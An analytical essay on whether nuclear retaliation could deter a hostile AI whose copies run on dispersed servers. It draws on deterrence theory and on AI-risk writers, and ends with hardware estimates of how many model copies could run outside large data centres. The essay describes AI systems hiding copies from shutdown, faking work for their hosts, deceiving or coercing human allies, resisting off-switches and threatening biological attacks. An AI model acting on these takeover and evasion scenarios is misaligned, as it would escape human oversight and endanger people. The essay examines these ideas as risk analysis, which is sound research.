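# Would nuclear retaliation have a target against AI spread across ordinary servers?

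## What must an opponent have for a nuclear threat to work?

Nuclear deterrence is the use of nuclear threats to discourage an attack. A government threatens to answer any attack with weapons that can destroy its rivals' cities within hours. Deterrence is older than nuclear weapons and also works in everyday life. David Coleman's encyclopedia entry *Deterrence* starts with a child who behaves for fear of a scolding and a would-be criminal who fears getting caught. In both cases, one party influences another's choice by threatening consequences that outweigh the gains. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war, and Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit nuclear deterrence with a central part in that outcome.

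Nuclear deterrence developed between states, each with a capital, a territory and a population. Some writers on AI risk have asked what would happen if the opponent were instead many copies of an AI system, acting together against people from computers scattered across many countries. The answer depends first on what a nuclear threat needs in order to work against any opponent, which Cold War strategists worked out in some detail.

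### Punishment and denial

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of discouraging an attack, and later writers rely on this distinction. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, as when a state fortifies its border so that a would-be invader expects to fail. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack possible but threatens the attacker with a loss afterwards. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, that people mostly deter crime in this second way, by threatening criminals with later harm rather than living behind electric wire, masonry walls and armed guards.

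A nuclear threat against a city is almost purely a threat of punishment. The United States threatened to destroy Soviet society if the Soviet Union attacked by surprise. Schelling pointed out that the hundred million deaths this threat involved would do nothing to stop the attack itself, especially if they came after it. The threat could work only by persuading Soviet leaders beforehand not to attack.

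Denial has some practical advantages over punishment. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a study of denial strategies, notes that a state can show its defences in exercises but has trouble conveying that it would really punish an attack afterwards. Defences also still protect the state if deterrence fails. Punishment has no such second use, so its value depends heavily on whether it can influence the opponent.

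### The power to hurt

Schelling based his account on the difference between brute force and what he called the power to hurt. Brute force takes, holds, disarms or kills regardless of what the other side wants, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. The power to hurt works only through the other side's wishes, so it needs "a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose." Schelling gives the example of a driver who forces his way through an intersection by relying on other drivers to value their cars and their limbs. The tactic is useless against a vehicle with nobody in it.

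Schelling thought hostages show the power to hurt in its purest form. Julius Caesar kept several hundred from the less reliable tribes of Gaul, which let him threaten those tribes without sending an expedition each time. In deterrence theory, a hostage is anything, captive or not, that an opponent values and that stays unharmed only while the opponent behaves. For most of history, an army had to beat the opposing army before it could do much to the population behind it. Nuclear weapons let each side destroy the other's cities without winning anything first, so the inhabitants of Moscow and New York became hostages. Strategists call a city, population or economy a countervalue target when it is struck or threatened because the opponent values it, whereas missile silos and airfields are targets because of what they can do.

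### What a threat of punishment requires

A nuclear threat works only if the threatener knows who the culprit is. The culprit must value something that the threatener can locate and reach with its weapons. The culprit must also believe that the threatener would really strike, but would hold back if the culprit complied.

*Beyond deterrence* treats attribution, the tracing of an attack to whoever carried it out, as a condition for deterrence. Few people worried about attribution during the Cold War, because few countries could have launched a large missile attack. An intrusion that passes through other people's computers is much harder to trace than a missile.

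It is easy to misjudge what an opponent values. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Robert Jervis gives the example of Pol Pot, the Cambodian dictator, who could not have been coerced by a threat to destroy his country's cities because his own regime had emptied them. Jervis also discusses an argument by Harold Brown, the American defence secretary at the end of the 1970s, that Soviet leaders valued the military, industrial and political sources of their power as well as the lives of their people, and that American targeting should reflect this. Jervis was less sure. If Soviet leaders believed their own claims about popular support, they might expect the Communist Party to re-emerge after a war, and the threat to destroy it would then frighten them less.

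Even an opponent with something to lose may defy a threat. In the 1960s Walt Rostow, an adviser to the American government, reasoned that Ho Chi Minh, the leader of North Vietnam, now had industry to protect and was "no longer a guerilla fighter with nothing to lose." North Vietnam then kept fighting despite almost unprecedented punishment. In Jervis's view, the Americans gave much attention to making their threats believable but missed that the North wanted reunification badly enough to fight the war they were threatening.

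Schelling describes an 1868 campaign that shows the need for a location. The Cheyenne could raid as they pleased while there was grass for their ponies, and General Sheridan of the United States Army could not bring them to battle. He therefore planned to attack in winter, when they were in camp and could no longer protect what they valued by moving their villages and animals.

An opponent must believe that the threatener is willing to carry out the threat, and this is often the hardest condition to meet. Russia invaded Ukraine despite the American arsenal. Goldstein and Salib attribute this to the stakes, arguing that the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States, so a threat to risk Russian nuclear retaliation over it would not have been credible. NATO faced a similar problem throughout the Cold War. Colonel Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence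 Strategy during the Cold War* lists making the American threat of punishment credible against an attack on Europe as one of the alliance's main problems. Jervis suspected that misjudged credibility causes more deterrence failures than misjudged values do, though he added that scholars know remarkably little about how leaders form these judgments.

The last requirement is a promise to hold back if the opponent complies. An opponent that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to comply. Schelling insisted that a threat needs this assurance, though it can be unspoken. Coercion also needs some overlap of interest, if only in avoiding damage to both sides, because two parties that each wanted only the other's ruin would have nothing to bargain over. Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, applied the logic of assurance to war itself in a 1962 speech. He proposed that even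 in a nuclear war the United States should aim at Soviet forces and leave Soviet cities standing. This was meant to give the Soviet Union the strongest possible reason to spare American cities, since it would still have its own to lose.

### Why the second strike has to survive

Weapons that can reach the target in peacetime may be destroyed before they can be used to retaliate. Schelling compared this to a gunfight in a Western town, where either man can kill the other but only the slower one dies.

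Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had already made the case at length in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He argued that two nuclear arsenals don't automatically cancel each other out, contrary to a common belief. One commentator had written that aggression would still be folly if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if the bombers were kept at ten different places, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, he put each bomber's chance of surviving the attack at around one in a million.

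What deters, on his account, is the capability to strike second. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, and he listed six hurdles that a force must clear to have it. The force must

1. operate steadily in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without serious accidents;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
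4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission;
5. get past fighters and anti-aircraft or anti-missile defences; and
6. destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

Different weapons are weak at different hurdles. Missile submarines survive well because they are hard to find, but an enemy can jam long-distance communications or destroy the centres that send the orders. A force with a nine-in-ten chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles would clear all five only about 59% of the time, if the chances were independent. An attacker nullifies a second strike by destroying, disabling or intercepting an opponent's nuclear forces so that retaliation does not arrive.

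The sixth hurdle depends on the opponent, which can make what it values harder to destroy. Wohlstetter considered a city of 900,000 people covering 40 square miles. If the residents had no shelters, five half-megaton weapons of the accuracy he assumed might kill half of them. Killing half would take about 60 weapons if they had shelters built to withstand 100 pounds of pressure per square inch, and perhaps more than a thousand if they had deep rock shelters.

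### A simple condition

Jervis puts the core of the theory in one sentence: one actor deters another by convincing him that the expected punishment outweighs the expected value of the action. The encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* writes the same thing as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the attack succeeds, *G* the attacker's gain if it does, *r* the chance that retaliation arrives, and *L* the loss that retaliation inflicts. The threat deters the attack when

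*p* × *G* < *r* × *L*.

Suppose a state is considering an attack on a nuclear power. It has an even chance of success (*p* = 0.5) and would gain 100 units of whatever it values. It also faces a 90% chance of retaliation (*r* = 0.9), in which it would lose 1,000 units. Its expected gain is 50 and its expected loss is 900, so it does not attack. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the quantities, and only their relative size matters.

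With these numbers, the threat works by a wide margin. Certain victory would raise the expected gain only to 100. If the chance of retaliation fell to 6%, the expected loss would be 60, still more than the expected gain of 50. This is roughly why a modest number of surviving weapons can deter a country with many cities. Wohlstetter's ten bombers fail the test because *r* is close to zero, and no plausible *L* makes up for that.

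A small *L* is a bigger problem for the threatener than a small *r*. A state can raise *r* by building better submarines or sturdier communications, but only as far as 1. In the example, if the attacker had less than 50 units to lose, even certain retaliation would not deter it. The threatener would then have to turn to denial, which lowers the attacker's expected gain. Cutting the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces that gain from 50 to 1, so a fairly small threatened loss is enough.

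The inequality assumes that an opponent loses nothing by holding back. Wohlstetter thought this assumption unsafe, since deterrence is "a matter of comparative risks." If Soviet leaders came to fear defeat in a peripheral war, revolt among their satellites or an American attack, striking first could look like the smaller risk. Schelling's assurance matters for the same reason. Suppose the state in the example believed there was an 85% chance of nuclear attack even if it kept the peace. Attacking would raise that chance only from 85% to 90%, adding 50 units of expected loss, equal to the expected gain. The threat would then have almost no deterrent effect, even though *r* and *L* had not changed.

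All four quantities are also the attacker's beliefs, and Jervis's history includes many leaders whose beliefs were wrong. The condition is useful for keeping track of an argument but poor at predicting what an attacker will do. It doesn't require the attacker to be a state, so it can also be applied to an AI system, given some idea of what *p*, *G*, *r* and *L* would be.

### Weights, running copies and accelerators

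A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. The file does nothing until a person or program loads it onto a computer that carries out the model's calculations. Each instance of the model working this way is a running copy, and many copies can run at the same time from identical weights. Large models usually need accelerators, which are chips designed for this sort of calculation, such as data-centre GPUs. Goldstein and Salib quote a well-known description of what this could amount to, a "country of geniuses" in every data centre, from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In their essay, such systems belong to an actual country, which still has cities that nuclear retaliation could destroy.

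A model copied to another computer also remains on the first, unlike an army, which leaves one province when it marches to another. Destroying one copy leaves the other complete, with everything the model learned in training, whereas an army that loses a division has to recruit and train another. Dispersal used to be expensive. Wohlstetter warned that every additional bomber base cost far more to build and run than the one extra weapon an enemy would need to destroy it. Storing another copy of a file costs almost nothing, but running one takes hardware and electricity at a physical location.

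## Who says a dispersed AI population would have nothing to retaliate against, and why?

Holden Karnofsky, an American writer on AI risk who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, based his argument about AI takeover on how easily a trained model can be copied. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he asked whether AI systems could defeat all human governments combined if they tried. By "defeat" he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He left aside whether AI systems would want to, and assumed for the sake of argument that they had joined forces against people.

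Karnofsky doesn't mention nuclear weapons in the post, so it is an inference that his AI systems would have little to fear from nuclear retaliation. He does describe deterrence in the other direction, since he thought AI systems might gain enough destructive power and human allies to make people hesitate to attack their base. His silence on nuclear weapons isn't unusual. According to an essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, military discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, generally leave out nuclear deterrence. Two people have come closer to making the connection. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky thanked for discussing the post with him, talked about mutually assured destruction in a 2023 interview. Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who wrote with Salib about AGI and nuclear deterrence between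 states, has also written about war between humans and AI systems that have no cities.

### Winning by numbers and hiding from shutdown

Karnofsky began with an older argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers" far beyond human ability that could, for example, design weapons quick and cheap to build yet powerful enough to overwhelm human militaries. Karnofsky expected many readers to find this convincing, but he thought the danger didn't depend on such superpowers. He considered AI systems that could do only what a person can do working remotely from a computer.

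Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A company that had just trained a human-level model could use the same computing power to run, on his estimate, several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money from skilled work and spend it on renting more computers. They could also research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. People would help them, some knowingly and some because the copies had deceived or threatened them. Eventually the copies would have enough money, equipment and human allies to overpower everyone else. They might well develop dangerous weapons along the way, and Karnofsky lists biological weapons as a possibility, but they wouldn't need weapons that only a superhuman intelligence could invent.

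Karnofsky accepted that people could respond by switching off the servers. If everyone could see what the AI systems were doing, he wrote, humans could attack or shut down "a few concentrated areas" holding most of the servers and greatly reduce the number of copies. He therefore expected the copies to look for computers that people could not or would not shut down. A human ally could rent servers under his own name, and the operation might look like an ordinary trading firm. Copies could also stay on a company's machines and fake evidence that they were doing its work. Karnofsky thought they would want at least one secure headquarters, but he allowed that they might split up across many sites, some hidden on other people's hardware.

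Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, gave a similar answer in *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a smarter-than-human AI to conceal its plans until it can escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might be running elsewhere on the internet or in a rogue state's data centre, or it might have worked out how to run smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. They too were answering a question about shutdown, and they don't discuss nuclear retaliation.

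Hiding from shutdown does give some protection from nuclear weapons, since a government can't aim a missile at a computer it can't find. But a government may know the exact coordinates of a data centre in a hostile country and still have no way to switch it off. In that case, the refuge in a rogue state would protect the AI only if other governments were unwilling to attack that state. Stolen computers would protect it because governments wouldn't know where they were.

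The AI systems Karnofsky describes also hide because shutdown would hurt their plans. They have something to lose, but they keep it out of people's reach. General Sheridan similarly struggled to reach the Cheyenne in summer.

### Copies that an AI could afford to lose

In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Shulman said that "mutually assured destruction may have much less deterrent value on rogue AI." His argument is about what an AI would value and depends very little on whether it can hide. He addresses nuclear deterrence more plainly than anything in Karnofsky's post does.

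Shulman pointed out that developers constantly create and destroy individual copies of a model during training. He thought the goals that survive this process would probably have little to do with keeping any single copy in existence. A group of copies with shared goals could then lose most of its members and still achieve them, as long as some copies survived with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy. Shulman imagined an AI with several remote facilities, each holding the tools to make more tools. It could start a nuclear war or release biological weapons, wait for the destruction to end, and then rebuild. Patel compared the copies to worker ants, which readily die to protect the queen because she passes on the colony's genes.

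In the previous section's example, a state held back because its expected gain was 50 units and its expected loss was 900. If the attacker were instead an AI with 10,000 running copies, it might have the same expected gain and face the same 90% chance of retaliation, which would destroy 9,900 of the copies. The surviving 100 could restore the rest once they had the hardware, so the AI might count the damage as a delay, equivalent to a loss of 20 units. Its expected loss would then be 18, less than its expected gain, so the threat would not deter it even though retaliation was very likely and would destroy nearly every copy. These numbers are invented, but the result depends heavily on whether the survivors could get new hardware.

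Shulman was describing a possible later position for an AI, after it had acquired some way to recover without people. Semiconductor factories depend on huge supply chains, and he said that equipment able to rebuild them would have to be very large if built with current technology, or else rely on technology the AI had yet to develop. Until the AI had such equipment, destroying the world's industry would also destroy the AI's means of replacing broken machines. He also said that large server farms are easy to identify, and that smaller chips could be dispersed but would still leave the AI relatively weak at an early stage.

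The copies would also have to share the same goals. Shulman thought that rival AI factions that coordinated badly would still lose from mutual destruction. If a faction lost all of its copies, the survival of copies with different goals would not make up for it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* doubted that AI systems with different owners could easily come to trust one another. Every method he had seen proposed for building such trust would also help human overseers inspect or control the systems.

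Other readers of the same post disagreed about how much an AI would lose in a catastrophe. One wrote that even North Korea's dictators restrain themselves somewhat to survive, whereas AI systems might be content to make the earth uninhabitable for people because they need different conditions to survive. Another wrote that defeating humanity would be pointless if the power plants then failed and all the AIs died. Both could be right about different AI systems, since the second objection no longer applies once machines can run the power plants.

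In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet use stronger wording than Shulman. All three are affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the American government. Their heading on rogue AI is cautious, saying that deterrence "might not make sense" against it, but in the text below they write that such an AI "cannot be coerced by the promise of retaliation." They argue that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives. They expect that economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may stop working on an AI once it can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

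This argument is weakened by its description of the AI as "highly capable" and "self-preserving," because such a system should be able to weigh a threat and would want to avoid being destroyed. Generous and colleagues' conclusion follows more easily from the other part of their description, in which the AI has already put its computers and power supply beyond anyone's reach. They treat this as one scenario among several and say that deterrence may remain viable in others. They refer to physical force in general and make no separate argument about nuclear weapons.

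*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that an AI needn't feel fear or pain for punishment to work on it, because agents pursue goals. They do so in the sense that they act in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, which requires no feelings. A threat to prevent one of those states of affairs could therefore affect what an agent does, provided that the agent took the threat into account. Schelling's description of the power to hurt allows for this, since he required a victim that could feel pain *or* had something to lose.

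### No civilians, cities or territory

The most explicit statement about missing targets is in Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI & Society*, 2026). He considers AI systems of roughly human-level power, because much weaker ones would pose little danger and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. He asks why such systems and humans might fight when war harms both.

His answer uses a standard model of war as failed bargaining. Two sides dispute a stock of resources. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war hasn't destroyed. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning and the war would destroy 20% of the stock. Each side can expect 40% of the original stock from fighting (0.5 × 0.8) but would get 50% from an even split, so both should prefer the split. War can still happen if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep to a deal.

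Goldstein gives several reasons why such trust might fail between humans and AI. One is the lack of what Schelling called focal points, which are obvious places for two sides to settle without discussion. For example, people who must all name the same positive number without talking tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline, a national border or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons can be a focal point, where each side stops because it expects the other to stop there too.

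His example of a choice between limited and total war shows why expectations matter. Each side receives 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side shows restraint, it receives nothing and the other receives 0.3. Each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Two sides that both want a limited war can end up in a total one because neither can count on the other's restraint.

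Restraint is easier to expect when both sides have similar things at stake. A state has a reason to spare enemy civilians if the enemy could kill its own civilians in return. Goldstein quotes McNamara's 1962 speech about sparing Soviet cities, and argues that an AI opponent might lack anything equivalent:

- **Civilians.** Any general-purpose AI system might take part in the fighting, so there may be no clear line between civilian and military AI. Humans would have no AI civilians to hold hostage in exchange for the safety of human ones.
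- **Territory.** Armies sometimes leave farms and homes standing partly because they want the other side to do the same. AI systems may have no land or physical resources that match these.
- **Cities.** The computers that run AI systems may stand inside human cities, so there may be no obvious way to attack them without killing large numbers of people.

Goldstein also suggests that nuclear weapons "may not pose a larger threat" to systems that exist mainly in the cloud. Part of the problem, Goldstein writes, is that "there may be no AI physical territory, and no AI cities."

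He was writing about how to limit a war rather than deter one, so applying his passage to nuclear deterrence requires a small inference. It is small because the same hostage cities served both purposes in the Cold War. Soviet leaders who feared for Moscow had a reason not to attack and, if war came anyway, a reason to spare New York. An opponent with no such city to lose would have neither reason.

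Goldstein's paper gives much less support to the claim that an AI would have nothing to lose. In his bargaining model, war destroys resources that the AI could otherwise have shared. He also expects AI systems to resist an off-switch, because a system that is turned off can't pursue its goals. He bases this on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources are useful for almost any goal. An AI that wanted data centres for this reason would mind losing them, whether or not it thought of them as its homeland. Goldstein also proposes creating some of the missing targets, for example by giving AI systems their own territory.

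### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets out the whole argument that nuclear deterrence would fail against a dispersed AI population. Putting their points together gives something like this:

1. A threat of nuclear punishment deters an attack only if the attacker expects to lose more from retaliation than it expects to gain by attacking.
2. Retaliation can cost an attacker only what it values, and only where the retaliator is able and willing to strike.
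3. A dispersed AI population has no cities, territory or civilians of its own.
4. People could not find most of the computers that its copies run on.
5. The population would not much mind losing the copies that people could find, because the others could continue the work and replace them.
6. Many of the computers that people could find stand in or near human cities, so governments would be unwilling to use nuclear weapons against them.
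7. The population would therefore expect to lose little from nuclear retaliation, and the threat would not deter it.

The first two steps restate ordinary deterrence theory. The third proves little on its own, though it seems central to the argument. A threat to Cambodia's cities could not have moved Pol Pot, but he may still have valued his army or his hold on power. An AI without cities might likewise value its computers, its electricity supply or a project that would take years to finish. The argument also has to show that retaliation could not do much damage to these.

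Steps 4, 5 and 6 are meant to do this, and each covers gaps left by the others. If people could find a fifth of the computers, the argument would hold only if the AI regarded that fifth as expendable or governments regarded it as too close to their own citizens. Even a single site would weaken the argument if people could find it, the AI could not do without it, and few people lived nearby. The steps also cover only copies and the computers they run on. *Lessons from the Cold War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that today's AI systems would eventually stop if humanity disappeared, because people run the data centres and power grids. A rogue AGI would therefore have something to lose until it could operate without people.

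A nuclear threat could also fail against an AI that has plenty to lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a possible security dilemma in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and the AI anticipates that they may try to shut it down. Even if nuclear weapons could destroy much of what it owned, the AI might attack because it expected to lose everything by waiting. Schelling thought every threat needs an assurance that the threatened party will be spared if it holds back, and this AI would have no such assurance.

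### Three claims that can each be true alone

People often say that such an AI would offer "nothing to retaliate against," which can mean that nobody can locate the AI, that it has nothing it would mind losing, or that nobody can strike what it has without killing people. Each claim weakens a different part of the threat of retaliation.

| Claim | What it changes in *p* × *G* < *r* × *L* | Who comes closest to supporting it |
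|---|---|---|
| Nobody can locate the AI | Lowers *r*, because retaliation has nowhere to go | Karnofsky; Yudkowsky and Soares |
| The AI has nothing it would mind losing | Lowers *L* | Shulman; Generous and colleagues, less clearly |
| Nobody can strike it without killing people | Lowers the *r* that the AI expects, because the threat is hard to believe | Goldstein |

An AI might keep all its copies in one secret data centre in an empty desert and need them for everything it plans to do. A nuclear strike there would kill almost nobody and would ruin the AI's plans, but no government would know where to aim. Only the first claim, that governments can't locate the target, is true of this AI, so finding the data centre would completely restore the threat of retaliation.

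Suppose that every government knows about the desert data centre, and that the AI inside wants only to release a pathogen and doesn't care whether it survives afterwards. Governments could locate and destroy it without harming anyone nearby, but threatening to do so would achieve nothing, even if the AI had no second copy. Shulman's version is less extreme. His AI cares about some copies and the equipment to rebuild, so a government that found all of that equipment would have something to threaten.

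An AI could also depend entirely on a well-known data centre in the middle of a large city. A nuclear threat against it would still be hard to believe, because carrying it out would kill the city's residents, who might be the threatening government's own citizens. If they belonged to another country, as with the rogue state's data centre that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the government would also risk war with that country. This problem is largely specific to nuclear weapons, since a government might be able to raid the building or cut off its electricity with few deaths.

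Shulman described another way an AI could deter governments, wherever its computers were. An AI that had shown it could kill most of humanity with a biological weapon could threaten to do so if anyone attacked its server farms. A government would know what to hit and might accept the deaths around the target, but it would fear the biological attack that could follow.

The claim that an AI's copies would be hidden can also undermine the claim that it wouldn't mind losing them. An AI that spends money and effort on hiding its copies shows that it would mind losing them, at least until it has built something that can replace them, because otherwise it would have much less reason to hide them.

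## How much capable AI could run outside a few large data centres?

An AI can hide only on computers that can run it. So the claim that people could not find most of its copies depends on how many suitable computers exist, who owns them and how many copies each one can run. Published figures on AI hardware are good enough for rough answers.

### Fitting a large model into one server

Mistral, a French AI company, unveiled its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) gives its size as one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model's weights. Mistral lists the model as open-weight, meaning that others may download the weights and run the model on their own hardware. According to Gerke's *Large 4*, the company will publish the weights at the end of October.

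A trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes (GB), or one terabyte, when each is stored in one byte, as is common. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives about the same size for the leading open-weight models.

To run such a model at full speed, a server has to keep the whole file in its accelerators' memory, which is much faster than the server's ordinary memory. A typical AI server has eight accelerators. Spheron, which rents out such servers, lists 80 GB of memory for NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, 141 GB for the later H200 and 192 GB for the B200.

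| Server | Total accelerator memory | Large 4 at one byte per parameter (1,000 GB) | Large 4 at half a byte per parameter (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | Does not fit | Fits |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | Barely fits | Fits |
| Eight B200s | 1,536 GB | Fits | Fits |

The H200 server has only 128 GB to spare, and it needs that space for the text its copies are working on. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one halves the file, usually with some loss of quality. This arithmetic matches Mistral's instructions for its previous large model, Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, slightly too many for eight H100s at one byte per parameter. Mistral says it runs on one server of H200s or B200s at one byte per parameter, and on one server of H100s or older A100s at about half a byte.

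A single server of a kind that many companies and universities own or rent can run one of the larger open-weight models of 2026. Smaller models need less hardware. According to heise's *Mistral AI*, four accelerators are enough to run Mistral Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion parameters.

### Machines without accelerators

Most of the world's servers have no accelerators. They run large models slowly, if at all, mainly because their memory is slow. A model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce each token, the computer has to read every parameter the model uses for it. Large 4 uses only some of its parameters at a time, about 49 billion according to Gerke, so the computer has to read about 49 GB per token.

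A server with enough ordinary memory to hold the whole terabyte of Large 4, and able to read 400 GB of it each second, could write about eight tokens a second (400 GB ÷ 49 GB per token). This is faster than most people type, but the server would have little capacity left to run a second copy at the same speed. An H200 server has eight GPUs, each of which reads its memory at about 4,800 GB a second. Most ordinary servers have far less than a terabyte of memory, so they couldn't hold Large 4.

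Several small machines can share one large model, with each holding some of its layers. About 42 home computers, each with a 24 GB graphics card, would have enough memory for Large 4. But every token would have to pass through all 42 in turn. If each transfer over the internet took a twentieth of a second, the group could work on many texts at once but would add only one token to each roughly every two seconds. The work would also stall whenever an owner switched off a computer that had no substitute.

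Small models run on much less powerful hardware. NVIDIA lists personal computers and small embedded devices among the machines that can run Mistral's Ministral 3 models, which have 3, 8 or 14 billion parameters. An AI made of such models could spread over a very large number of computers, but its copies would be much weaker than the human-level ones Karnofsky describes.

### How many copies could the world's hardware run?

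A server can use one loaded set of weights for many separate tasks at once. Each task counts as a running copy, so a single server can run a hundred or more copies of a large model. Karnofsky's argument still requires an enormous number of servers, because the AI systems in it win by outnumbering people.

A footnote to his Cold Takes post explains where "several hundred million copies" comes from. He adapted two estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and applied them to a human-level AI arriving around 2036. Training it would take 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A running copy would need 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could therefore pay for

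10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to run for one year. Running them all at the same time would take

300 million × 10^14 = 3 × 10^22 FLOP per second.

An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision that developers often use for training. Karnofsky's population of 300 million copies would therefore need about 30 million H100s running at full speed. He assumed that each copy would need a tenth of the computing power in the central estimate from Cotra's report. With the central estimate, the same population would need about 300 million H100s.

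The world had fewer than 30 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and other trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that all the AI accelerators sold in recent years are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the estimate to January 2026 and adds that the hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power.

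Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled during 2025, which suggests that about 10 million of the 15 million were added that year. It finds that the amount added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued, 2026 would add 25 million and bring the total to about 40 million. Karnofsky's population would then fit on the world's accelerators, but it would occupy three-quarters of them.

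Current models need much less computing power to run than Karnofsky assumed. A model does roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so Large 4 needs about 10^11 FLOP per token. A copy writing 40 tokens (about 30 words) a second would need 4 × 10^12 FLOP per second, one twenty-fifth of his figure. In theory, 300 million such copies would need only 1.2 million H100s.

That number is too low in practice, because accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. NVIDIA says that its GB200 system, running Large 3, which uses 41 billion parameters per token, produces more than five million tokens a second per megawatt, at 40 tokens a second for each user. That works out at about 125,000 copies per megawatt, so a more realistic estimate is that 300 million copies would need 2.4 gigawatts. This is about a quarter of the power that all the accelerators in Epoch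 AI's January estimate required.

NVIDIA sells the system, so its figure is probably close to a best case, and it applies to new hardware of the kind that large data centres buy first. NVIDIA claims up to a tenfold advantage over the older H200, so H200s might run as few as 12,500 copies per megawatt. At that rate, a server with eight H200s, which draws about 10 kilowatts, could run about 125 copies. The table applies this rate to populations of different sizes. The last column uses Mistral's price for text written by Large 4, $2.10 per million tokens, or about $2,650 a year for one copy writing without a break.

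| Running copies | H200 servers | Power | Share of the 15 million H100-equivalents | Yearly cost at Mistral's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8 megawatts | 0.004% | $26 million |
| 1 million | 8,000 | 80 megawatts | 0.4% | $2.6 billion |
| 300 million | 2.4 million | 24 gigawatts | 128% | $800 billion |

These sums are rough. Copies that work on long documents or projects need more memory, so fewer would fit on each server. Mistral's price includes any profit the company makes and doesn't cover the text a copy has to read. More importantly, a copy of Large 3 or Large 4 can't replace a skilled worker as Karnofsky's copies can. Gerke notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have models that score well above Large 4 on tests of software development, and those companies don't publish how much computing power a copy needs. A model capable of defeating humanity might cost far more to run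 than Large 4, or later research might make it cheaper.

### Who owns the accelerators and where they are

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the total was 15 million H100-equivalents, everyone else had about 4.4 million.

Those 4.4 million belong to AI developers, smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cannot assign a "significant minority" of the world's computing power to any named company or major customer group. Its estimates for China leave out smuggled chips.

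The hardware is also concentrated in relatively few places. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, found partly through satellite images and building permits, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI put the largest site in June 2025 at the equivalent of 300,000 H100 chips and found that the computing power of the largest site doubles every seven months. On that trend, the largest site would have had the equivalent of about a million H100s by the middle of 2026.

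The other 56% is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI is still adding sites to its database, and even an unlisted data centre has an owner, a power supplier and usually a planning record. A government could learn much more than a research group that relies on public information.

Knowing who owns a machine also doesn't show who is using it, because the large cloud companies rent accelerators to thousands of customers. The human allies Karnofsky describes could be among them. Copies running on a rented server in a large data centre would be hard to distinguish from other customers' work. But the building's address would be known, and its owner could cut the copies off as soon as it identified the account. The copies would need machines elsewhere to stay out of reach of the five largest owners.

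Even these machines could run about 70 million copies of Large 3, at about 16 copies on each of 4.4 million H200s. But to run that many, the AI would have to take over every accelerator outside the five companies, and the owners would notice if all their existing work stopped. The fakery that Karnofsky suggests would be difficult to sustain across millions of machines when customers check the results.

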